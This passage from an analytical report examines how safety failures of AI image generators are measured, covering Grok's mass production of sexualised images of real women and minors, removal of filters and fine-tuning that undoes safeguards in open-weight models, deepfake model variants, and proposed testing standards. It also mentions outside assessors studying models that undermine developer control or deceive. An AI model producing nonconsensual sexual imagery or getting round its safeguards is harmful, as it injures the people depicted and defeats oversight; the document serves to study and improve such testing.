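Classification errors could affect the estimate much more than sampling error. If software wrongly flagged just 0.5% of images as sexualised pictures of children, it would flag 100 in a sample of 20,000 that contained none. The estimate of 23,000 is therefore only as reliable as the human checking behind the count of 101. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, so three million is not a count of nonconsensual images.

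The counts nevertheless agree well. The Times's figure is equivalent to 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The Center's total includes men and children, but almost two million of its images showed women, or about 180,000 a day. Oh's hourly figure is equivalent to about 160,000 a day. All three relied on some kind of judgement about what counts as sexual and could share the same bias, but any plausible correction would still leave a very large number.

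AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also reported illegal Nazi and ISIS material, and found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure is not comparable with the Center's 0.5% because it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and images that were not sexualised. It also depends on how well a single AI model, Google's Gemini, which judged the ages, can tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

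X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January. Particle.news also lists a ban on putting real people into revealing clothes and a block on the feature in places where such images are illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other governments opened or widened investigations. An X spokesperson told the press that month that the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends the accounts responsible.

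The restrictions on X did not end the problem, because Grok was also available as a separate app. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted later in January that the app was reportedly still undressing real people in images. Testers can show that the app still does this, but they can't count the images as researchers did on X, because pictures made in the app don't appear in a public feed.

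On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, filed separate, similar lawsuits under their states' consumer protection laws. The defendants include X Corp. and SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Virginia's allegation that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to a lagging product and marketed a mode "built to produce nudity". Oregon alleges that the companies promoted Grok and X as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM, according to Duncan's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), written for the state's justice department. The states have yet to prove these allegations. The companies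 did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

The January counts can help show what Grok produced, but not what xAI knew beforehand. If the company tested the editing feature before launch and saw these failures, the problem was its decision to release the product. If it didn't test, or tested badly, Grok would be an unusually harmful example of the lag in testing. The lawsuits could reveal which happened, since US courts can order a defendant to hand over internal records.

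### Why a failure is easier to prove than a rate

One forged memo proves that a service can produce them but doesn't show how many people make them. The Brennan Center and NewsGuard chose requests that a service ought to refuse, and most customers never send anything similar, so a failure rate of 80% on those requests is weak evidence of what a service produces day to day.

A high failure rate also doesn't prove that the fakes matter in an election. PolitiFact found that many viral fakes in the 2024 campaign were genuine pictures or recordings that someone had deceptively edited without AI. In October 2026, NewsGuard's tracker listed 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, but EconoTimes points out that the tracker doesn't establish that AI was involved in all of them. The counts on X come much closer to ordinary use than any of the election tests, and they were possible only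 because Grok published its images.

Even the failure rate on an auditor's own requests is hard to measure, because generators return different pictures each time. NewsGuard's 2 out of 20 for DALL·E is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If a tester sees no failures in $n$ independent tries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% level of confidence. Forty clean results therefore leave room for a rate of about 7%, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Comparing two dates is harder still. An auditor who wanted a good chance (80%) of noticing that a service's failure rate had halved from 10% to 5% would need about 430 pictures from each date.

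The apparent change in Meta AI could be due to chance. If Meta AI made the fake executive order half the time and nothing changed between April and October, a tester who asked once on each date would still see a refusal followed by a fake in a quarter of cases. The change in ChatGPT is more convincing because it appeared consistently across many requests.

Audits of text models are often much larger:

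| Audit | What it tested | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) | Text | Over 12,000 queries to 12 models, repeated almost daily for about four months |
| ISD, 2026 | Text | 400 answers from each of six models |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | Images | 40 requests to each of four tools |
| Tow Center, 2025 | Images and video | Fifteen public figures on each of six tools |
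| NewsGuard, earlier test | Images | 20 requests to each of three tools |

The most ambitious text audit used 12,000 queries, made by combining 573 questions with 22 variations in wording. This was possible because a program can send text queries and store the answers cheaply. Image auditors often can't do the same, since some services, including Midjourney, have no suitable programming interface (a way for software to send requests directly). The Center for Countering Digital Hate and NewsGuard tested Midjourney with only 40 and 20 requests, respectively.

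A programming interface may not behave like the product that the public uses. When election officials and researchers rated five chatbots in early 2024, Meta objected that they had not tested its consumer product (Fortune, 2024). Its spokesperson said that Meta AI had mostly directed people to official sources when the company gave it the same prompts (Washington Examiner, *Popular chatbots generating false election information could mislead voters*). Image services have the same problem, as Cheng and colleagues' results for the two versions of DALL·E 3 showed. An auditor can test the developer version thousands of times or the public version a few dozen times, and the company can object to either choice.

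Companies also change their services without telling auditors. The Brennan Center's study took seven months, long enough for several of the products to change, and Grok's explanation about disallowed activities disappeared between two of the runs. OpenAI released new image models in April and September 2026, so the October rerun could not separate the effect of a new model from that of a stricter election-season rule. OpenAI then replaced that model in November. Each audit needs a date, and preferably a version number, so that it can be compared with the next one.

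Outside auditors can work only as long as the company allows it. Requesting banned pictures breaks the terms of use even when the purpose is testing, so the company can close a tester's account. Companies can also stop researchers from collecting data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual images that people had made with AI and posted there without consent. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed six social platforms and found, according to EconoTimes, that researchers have little or no access to the platforms' AI features and that the US has no framework requiring the companies to disclose information about those features or assess their risks.

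## Open-weight models and the removal of filters

An auditor who has downloaded a model's weights can test it without a customer account, and the model does not change between tests. But the developer cannot stop other people who have the weights from removing the model's safeguards.

### What a packaged filter protects

Some developers release an open-weight generator together with an output classifier, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in 2022. But people who download both can run the generator without the classifier.

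The filter still protects users from nudity they didn't ask for, and it helps businesses that build ordinary products on the model. But it doesn't protect a woman whose photograph someone wants to turn into pornography, because that person will remove the filter.

A safety test of the complete package can therefore be misleading. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the classifier cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%, but the rate returns to 20% if a user removes the classifier. If the user then trains the model further on pornography, the rate may rise above 20%, and neither figure can be used to predict by how much.

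### Seven models without their filters

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* tested the weights alone. The researchers switched off all external safeguards on two diffusion models, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and five unified models. They sent each model 1,184 hostile requests and made ten pictures per request, 82,880 in all. OpenAI's moderation service judged the pictures. The researchers later repeated the scoring with a separate filter for explicit pictures in place. These are the shares of unsafe pictures for four of the models on the most detailed requests:

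| Model | Type | No filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| TokenFlow | Unified | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Janus Pro | Unified | 61.3% | 44.3% |

The filter made no difference to TokenFlow, probably because that model cannot draw explicit pictures and its failures were of other kinds.

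The diffusion models scored lower partly because they failed to carry out some requests. On 50 requests written in rough online-forum slang, 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, showing garbled shapes or just the words of the request. The judge rated nearly all damaged pictures safe, so this model could not have scored much above 20% on those requests even if every intact picture had been unsafe. When the researchers translated the detailed requests into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because they could not follow them, while the unified model VILA-U produced unsafe pictures 24% of the time.

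The ranking also depends on the judge. The researchers had checked three judges against human ratings. With the second-best of these, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 38% on the detailed requests and Janus, a unified model, scored 31%. The researchers call the two sets of results consistent, but only the broad pattern is the same in both.

If a model is safe only because it misunderstands requests, a successor that understands them may be unsafe. *No Safe Dose* tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. The researchers suggest that newer models draw better, and that developers filter their training pictures for nudity but not for much else.

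### What the training pictures contribute

The comparison described earlier, between models trained with and without unsafe pictures, belongs to a larger experiment in *No Safe Dose*, whose first author works at Black Forest Labs. The researchers varied both the size of the picture collection and the share of it that a classifier had labelled unsafe, then sent each version 10,000 requests, nine tenths of them hostile. With about eight million training pictures, the results were:

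| Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first 1.2% of unsafe pictures did more damage than the last 4.6%. The researchers summarise the pattern with a curve that levels off:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\times\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Here $p$ is the percentage of unsafe training pictures and $q$ the percentage of unsafe output. The curve suggests that a fairly good data filter may achieve less than its developer expects. If a filter removes 90% of the unsafe pictures from a collection that is 9.6% unsafe, about 1% of the remaining pictures are unsafe. The predicted unsafe output falls from 26.3% to 21.5%, only half the improvement that a perfect filter would bring. The curve is a rough guide because it is based on seven trained models, and repeated runs with no unsafe training pictures produced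 between 11.4% and 20.1% unsafe output.

The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of eight million pictures and 26.2% in a collection of one million. On harmless requests, every version produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so a developer who tests only ordinary use would not notice the difference.

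Even after all the unsafe pictures were removed from the training data, the model still produced a substantial share of unsafe images. When the researchers kept only pictures that four separate classifiers all considered safe, the rate of unsafe output was still 13.6%. Training on filtered photographs from the web gave 23.1%, so the artificial origin of the other training pictures was not the cause. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%. The remaining unsafe images most likely occur because the model combines harmless things it has learned into something harmful.

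Further training then undid much of the benefit. The researchers trained the models on about 3,350 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated harmless. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the cleanest model, and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model with 1.2% unsafe training pictures. The advantage of clean data shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The researchers were not trying to make the models less safe, so a developer's safety figures may not apply even to a copy that a hobbyist has fine-tuned to improve it.

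The study does not cover CSAM or nonconsensual intimate imagery as the law defines them, because the researchers could not legally train or test on such material.

### Abuse images in a public training set

The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. Comparison with databases of known abuse material confirmed more than 1,000 images, and the true number was probably higher.

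LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the list, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. The new version helped future developers but could not change models that people had already trained and downloaded.

The confirmed images were roughly one in five million, so they are unlikely to be the main reason the models could produce abuse imagery. The list also contained much adult pornography and many ordinary pictures of children, and a model can combine the two. The finding matters more as evidence that developers used the data without an adequate check and that real victims' images went into the training. Thiel could make the discovery only because the list was public, and outsiders cannot run the same audit on a company that keeps its training data secret.

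### Safeguards meant to last

Filtering the training data and erasing concepts from the finished weights both change the model itself, so users cannot simply switch them off.

Stable Diffusion offers a natural experiment on filtering training data. Stability AI trained version 1 on largely unfiltered pictures and version 2, released in November 2022, on data with most of the adult content removed. The technical report for SDXL, released in 2023, does not describe any such filtering. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues counted the variants of each model on the largest site for sharing them. A variant is a modified copy of a model, or a small add-on file that changes what the model draws.

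| Base model | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Filtering probably produced the fall from 37,075 to 186 in part by driving users away. The ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 ordinary variants, against some 76,000 for version 1, so people avoided it for nearly every purpose. Some users complained that it couldn't make sexual pictures, and others that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Losing users gives a company a commercial reason not to repeat the filtering, and Kamachee and colleagues infer from SDXL's popularity for sexual content that Stability AI did reverse course.

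A developer's statement that it filtered its training data doesn't guarantee much. The company behind one of the open video models most used for sexual content reported filtering all its training data, but it did so in a single sentence and gave no details.

Concept erasure takes less computation because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model from scratch. In a common version, the developer trains the finished model a little more so that, when a prompt mentions nudity, the model predicts the noise it would have predicted without that word. This weakens the connection between the word and the image, but the model may keep much of its ability to generate the image, which would explain why most erasure methods are brittle. According to Kamachee and colleagues, adversarial prompts or a small amount of further training can partly restore what the developer erased.

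Newer methods try to keep erased concepts from returning after further training. In one 2025 experiment, an erased concept stayed suppressed through up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. As a rough comparison, the training on harmless pictures in *No Safe Dose* took 20,000 steps. A determined person with enough time can probably overcome the protection, but many people who could turn off a filter would not do the extra work.

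### Counting what people build

Most variants are harmless, and many copy the style of a particular artist or cartoon, but some depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the variants on the largest sharing site that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The people tagged as celebrities included one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

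The Oxford Internet Institute team also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on two sites. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

The count could overstate or understate misuse. For ethical reasons, the team generated no pictures, so they did not check what the variants could do. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had "nude", though the site's ban on sexual images of real people gave makers a reason to avoid such words. Some people surely used the files for harmless pictures, but the researchers could not see private sharing, and one download can produce any number of images.

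In May 2025 the site promised to remove all variants that depict real people, according to an update to the Oxford press release *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Users then organised an effort to save more than 5,000 of these variants and upload them elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed on the new host for nearly five months despite repeated requests to take them down.

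*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) measured this kind of survival across eight sites. By the end of May 2026, the study had found 23,947 variants whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, using a language model to sort the search results. About three quarters advertised sexual content, and 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors. Hosting sites had copied 41% of the total from one another, and 12% remained available after their original site had banned them.

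These totals exceed the number of distinct variants because Wang and colleagues count each version and each copy separately. Their definition of harm includes copyright infringement, which applied to 38%. When two people checked a sample of 500, they found that the language model had sorted 90% of it correctly.

Researchers also tested 170 variants that other people had made from 18 general models, along with the general models themselves. A judge model rated the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07, and the variants averaged 3.42 on requests for the kind of harm they advertised, or 3.49 with the special keywords their makers recommended. The gap is small partly because the general models already scored badly. The comparison is slightly uneven because the general models' average covers all the requests, not just those for a particular kind of harm. These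 averages would also miss the main danger of a variant made to depict one particular woman, because the judge did not score whether she was recognisable.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation counts images that its analysts have seen, whereas counts of model variants show only what people can make. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, and the monthly average almost tripled.

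The new figures cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026). They should not be compared with the 8,029 items that the IWF reported for 2025, because 3,443 of those were videos (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

The measured growth in AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery depends heavily on whether one counts reports or individual images and videos, because a single report can lead to one picture or to thousands. According to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the number of realistic AI-generated images and videos rose by 14% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of reports containing them rose by 154%, from 193 to 491.

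The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) learns of material from the public, companies and the police, and also searches for it. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images showing the same child, so the number of images doesn't show how many children are depicted. Images that offenders keep on their own computers may never be counted.

These totals also do not separate images made with open-weight models from those made with commercial services. They are good evidence that the problem is serious and probably growing, but not of how much of it any particular release caused. InternetUA reports that a British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves had already received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered pictures in 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

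### What developers test before release

Because people modify open-weight models, a developer who wants to predict the effects of a release has to modify a copy too. The developer can train the copy on the kind of material that misusers would choose and measure how much training it takes before the safeguards fail. This is illegal with child abuse images, but not with pictures of consenting adults.

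Few developers report testing open-weight models for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open video models and wrote to all the developers. One report described tests for sexual content, and another developer mentioned some in a brief email. None mentioned testing a model after further training. Two of the ten models came from Stability AI. Its licences forbade nonconsensual intimate imagery, but its technical reports described neither data filtering nor tests for such imagery. The company had not publicly reported red teaming the first Stable Diffusion for it either. It may have run tests that it described elsewhere or did not disclose.

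Black Forest Labs has disclosed more about its safety work, but its tests did not cover modified weights either. That omission matters because people modify its FLUX models to depict real people. By Hawkins and colleagues' count, such add-ons made up 44% of the new FLUX add-ons on the largest sharing site in December 2024, four months after the first FLUX models came out. These data predate the company's 2026 account of its safety work and don't show whether its later models are harder to adapt.

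### Open text models have the same weakness

Chatbots acquire refusals late in training, and further training can remove them. This can happen by accident, as it seems to have done with some of the open unified models that Peng and colleagues tested. People also remove refusals on purpose and share the modified models.

Some developers of text models have at least measured the danger. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with its own closed models and other open ones. Kamachee and colleagues cite this work as an example of the testing that was missing from the video developers' reports, though they say such testing is uncommon for open-weight models in general.

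Data filtering may also protect text models better than image generators. In a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, text models trained without documents on biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such documents. Making a dangerous pathogen requires many specific facts, which a model cannot easily work out from harmless text. To make a picture of a naked celebrity, an image generator needs only a face and a body, both of which appear many times in its training data.

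### Is openness worth the risk?

Most of the evidence here exists because researchers had the models' weights. They could turn off the filters, generate tens of thousands of images without anyone's permission and retrain models from scratch. Because Rando and colleagues could read the code of Stable Diffusion's filter, they found that it did not check for violence. A company that runs a closed service can keep such a fault secret and change the product before anyone repeats the test.

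When researchers find a fault in an open-weight model, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 4,812 of the harmful variants came from the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 families, which date from 2022. Only one other family had more. Many of these variants may be years old, but people could still download them in 2026.

Defenders of open release sometimes reply that one more model adds little harm because capable ones are already available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, arguing that obstacles reduce harm even when they don't prevent it. The release of FLUX is some evidence for their view. Stable Diffusion was already freely available in August 2024, yet uploads of celebrity variants jumped when FLUX appeared, which suggests that a better model makes a difference. Stable Diffusion 2 is evidence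 for both sides. Few people took the trouble to retrain it for sexual content, but they had little reason to because version 1 was still available.

Open weights also help outside testers less than it first appears, because testers usually get the weights on the same day as everyone else. By the time they publish, their findings can improve only the next model. Kamachee and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. For example, developers could first let people train the model further on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see what they try to make and can still decide not to publish the weights.

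## What testing on a par with text models would require

Outside testers can now examine text models before release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR sent each company a private report and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which included only the confidential details that the companies had approved.

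In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff almost the same access as its employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same complaint but still counts the agreements as progress.

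### Does any of this cover images?

The four assessors at OpenAI have these tasks:

| Assessor | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the monitors meant to catch it |
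| Goodfire | Researchers who study model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training |

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". That focus leaves out what customers make with the image tools. Earlier outside tests had a similar focus. OpenAI's examples of those for GPT-5 were autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

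Other outside evaluations don't test the safety of image generators either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra kept to its assigned tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public table launched in December 2026, compares how often AI agents cheat.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could still improve the testing of image generators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December. Four of them, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, offer image generators. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later and could include image safeguards. Midjourney and Black Forest Labs are not among the six.

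Image generators don't need all the tests that text models do. A plain diffusion model doesn't make plans, for example, so there is no reason to test it for covert sabotage. But some of the reasons for giving outsiders more access apply to both. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate, partly because many risks depend on the controls around a model. This is especially true of image services, which rely heavily on filters. Assessors would therefore need to run the generator with its filters off, see the filter thresholds and read the records of flagged images.

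The publication terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) are also worth copying. Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. An assessor with those rights could at least have told the public that sample sizes were missing from the September 2026 image card.

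### Scenarios, not just categories

OpenAI's September card gives a failure rate for "sexual content", but that heading doesn't show who is trying to do what, or how persistently. A named misuse scenario specifies what the person wants, what they start with, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

For example, a test might assume that the attacker has an ordinary paid account, one clothed photograph of an adult colleague, and up to fifty attempts in an evening. The attack succeeds if any image is a realistic nude that people who know the colleague would recognise as her. Fixing the number of attempts in advance also avoids the confusion over attack success rates that made many earlier studies impossible to compare.

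Companies should report how often their image generators produce images that meet the legal definition of nudification and, separately, how often they produce sexualised images of real people more generally. The EU's new ban on nudification covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes partial nudity in which the intimate parts stay covered, so many of the pictures of women in bikinis that Grok made in January 2026 would probably fall outside it. A company that tested only against the legal definition could get a perfect score and still cause the same outcry as Grok did.

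A good test of functional visual harm would include the people the image is meant to fool. Testers could show letting agents a mix of genuine and generated payslips from an invented employer, on a phone, and count how often they accept the generated ones. They could then repeat the exercise with bank staff who have the original file and time to examine it. The results would help settle whether Zhu and colleagues' high usability scores or Vinogradov's doubts about forensic detail better reflect the danger. This would cost more than asking an AI model to rate the pictures, so it makes sense only for a few important scenarios.

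Testers should also run each scenario as a plain request, an edit, a combination of uploaded pictures, and a long exchange. An overall average would hide differences between these uses. On UniSAFE, for example, GPT-5 failed more often on combined pictures than on plain requests. In long exchanges, the tester should choose each message after seeing the last picture instead of following a script. The tester should then report both the share of conversations and the share of images that contained a violation.

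Publishing such tests might help abusers, which is a good reason to withhold the requests, the harmful images and any method that worked. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the scenarios, sample sizes and failure rates. Failure rates would show abusers which service is weakest, but many abusers can already find this out by trying a few services, which a school choosing an image tool can't reasonably do.

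An outside body could run the tests itself and keep most of the requests secret so that developers couldn't train on them. It could give developers a fixed period to fix faults before publishing the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure periods for its current assessors, so the company already has a procedure it could adapt.

### The weights and the whole service

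A service can get a good score because its generator avoids harmful content or because its filters catch nearly all of it. The difference matters for predicting what happens when a filter fails or when a company sells the same generator to another business, though customers may not care about it. The company should publish separate results for the generator without filters, for each filter and for the complete service. OpenAI's April 2026 card comes fairly close to this.

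Service-level tests don't cover the copies of open-weight models that people run themselves, so developers should also test the weights in three conditions: with the packaged filters, without them, and after further training by someone trying to undo the safeguards. For the third condition, they should plot the failure rate against the amount of training, so readers can see whether the safeguards withstand an hour of training or a week of it.

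Someone with a bigger budget could go beyond the range the test covers. The test is most useful before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

### Judges and harmless requests

Every failure rate should come with the judge's precision and recall, measured on human-labelled images from the same service, because judges' errors differ between services. This takes more labelling than the usual spot check. To measure a recall of about 70% to within five percentage points, people need to label about 320 true violations. To find that many, they have to look through about 1,150 images if 28% are violations, as in Kharlapenko and colleagues' nudity set for DALL·E 3, or about 16,000 if 2% are.

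Running the generator with its filters off would produce violations faster. But images that get past an output classifier are probably harder to judge than those it blocks, so an automated judge's recall on unfiltered images may overstate its recall on those that get past. People should still check every flagged image in the final test and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Over-blocking is much easier to measure, since the requests are harmless and testers can keep and share the results. One set of requests should come from ordinary use, with personal details removed, and another from difficult areas such as medicine, art and news. Testers should report the block rate for each set separately, because a filter that blocks 1% of ordinary requests could still block half of those from a medical illustrator.

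The EU ban makes these figures more important because it penalizes inadequate safeguards but not excessive caution. The law explicitly allows medical uses and some artistic nudes, but a company that blocks all nudity risks no fine under the ban.

### How many images are enough

The $3/n$ rule for a clean result, used earlier to assess outside audits, comes from the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials. If a service fails on a share $p$ of hostile requests, this chance is $(1-p)^n$, and the rule gives the value of $p$ that makes it 5%:

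$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model produces no violations in 300 independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%. With none in 3,000 trials, the rate could be as high as about 0.1%. ChatGPT Images 2.5 had a 0.00% violation rate for extremism, but that test may have included as few as 39 requests, in which case the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

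The number of violations implied by a 0.1% failure rate depends on how common hostile requests are. If a service made a million images a day and all of them came from requests like those in the test, it would produce 1,000 violations a day. Real traffic is mostly harmless, and if one request in a thousand were hostile, the service would produce about one violation a day. Only the company can estimate the share of hostile requests from its records, and it should publish that estimate with the failure rate.

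All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester sends one request 3,000 times and gets no violations. That is good evidence that this request seldom produces a violation, but almost no evidence about a different request, which may produce one every time. Each repeat uses different random noise, which changes the image, but the wording, the filters' response to it and how well the generator can depict the subject stay largely the same.

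Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of images per request and $\rho$ measures how alike the results of one request are. It is 0 if repeats of a request are no more alike than results from different requests, and 1 if each request either always works or never does. Here is what a clean result would mean for 3,000 images made from 300 requests, ten images each:

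| Likeness of repeats ($\rho$) | Effective trials | Highest likely failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% |

If a test finds no failures, the tester has none to compare and can't tell which row applies. The cautious choice is the last row, which counts requests and ignores the repeats. To get the full benefit of 3,000 images, the tester needs 3,000 different requests. Even these may overlap if they are rewordings of a few ideas. UniSAFE, for example, uses each of its target pictures in four tasks.

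Running the same request repeatedly measures what a persistent user can achieve. A sensible design would run many requests once each and a smaller set fifty times each, and report the two results separately.

An imperfect judge weakens a clean result further. If the judge catches only 70% of violations, finding none in 3,000 independent trials puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.14%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect judge.

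The totals are large but not unreasonable. Testing OpenAI's nine categories across four ways of using the product, with 3,000 trials for each combination, would require 108,000 images. At GPT-4V's 2024 price of $20 per 1,000 images, automatic judging would cost $2,160. If the judge flagged 5% of the images and a person spent 30 seconds checking each flagged image, the checking would take 45 hours. Writing enough different requests, generating the images and having people label examples to calibrate the judge would add to the cost.

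### Testing again after an update

OpenAI released three new image models in 2026, and a four-month assessment like Apollo's would have been hard to repeat for each one. Filters and policies can also change without a new model. METR designed its early 2026 exercise to repeat periodically, whether or not the companies had released anything. Image services need such regular checks as well as a test for each new model. Half the requests could stay the same to make tests easier to compare, while the other half should be new, in case the company has fixed only the problems that the old requests exposed.

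Small changes in an already low failure rate are very hard to detect. A tester would need about 23,500 independent trials of each version of a service to have an 80% chance of detecting that its failure rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% in the generator without its filters takes only about 900 trials of each version. Publishing separate results for the generator and filters therefore makes it easier to see when one gets worse, since each fails often enough for testers to detect a change with a modest number of trials. Testers still have to run the complete service, because two filters that each seem unchanged may have begun to miss the same images.

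### What the law already demands

The EU's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act, along with a ban on AI systems that produce CSAM. A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

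The law's recitals (introductory passages that guide how to read it) describe adequate safeguards as those that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Neither the prohibitions nor the recitals order developers to run or publish an evaluation, but it is hard to see how a company could show that its safeguards meet this standard without testing them.

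The law sets no maximum failure rate or minimum sample size. It also doesn't define "reproducible" statistically, though an image that appears once in 3,000 tries can reappear if enough people keep asking. The law refers to the state of the art, but companies publish few comparable results. Without knowing how well the best safeguards work, a regulator can't easily tell whether a particular company has fallen behind.

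The European Commission could make these terms more precise in its guidelines for the two bans. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission could ask for sample sizes, judges' error rates and results for edited photographs, the last of which are especially relevant to nudification.

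With open-weight models, a further difficulty is that a developer could argue that removing a packaged filter is a significant technical modification, and that it is therefore not responsible for the resulting images. That argument would be more convincing if someone had trained the model extensively than if they had changed one setting. Under the recitals, which mention open-source releases, corrective measures should take account of how the developer distributes the system, but the recitals do not settle which modifications count as significant.

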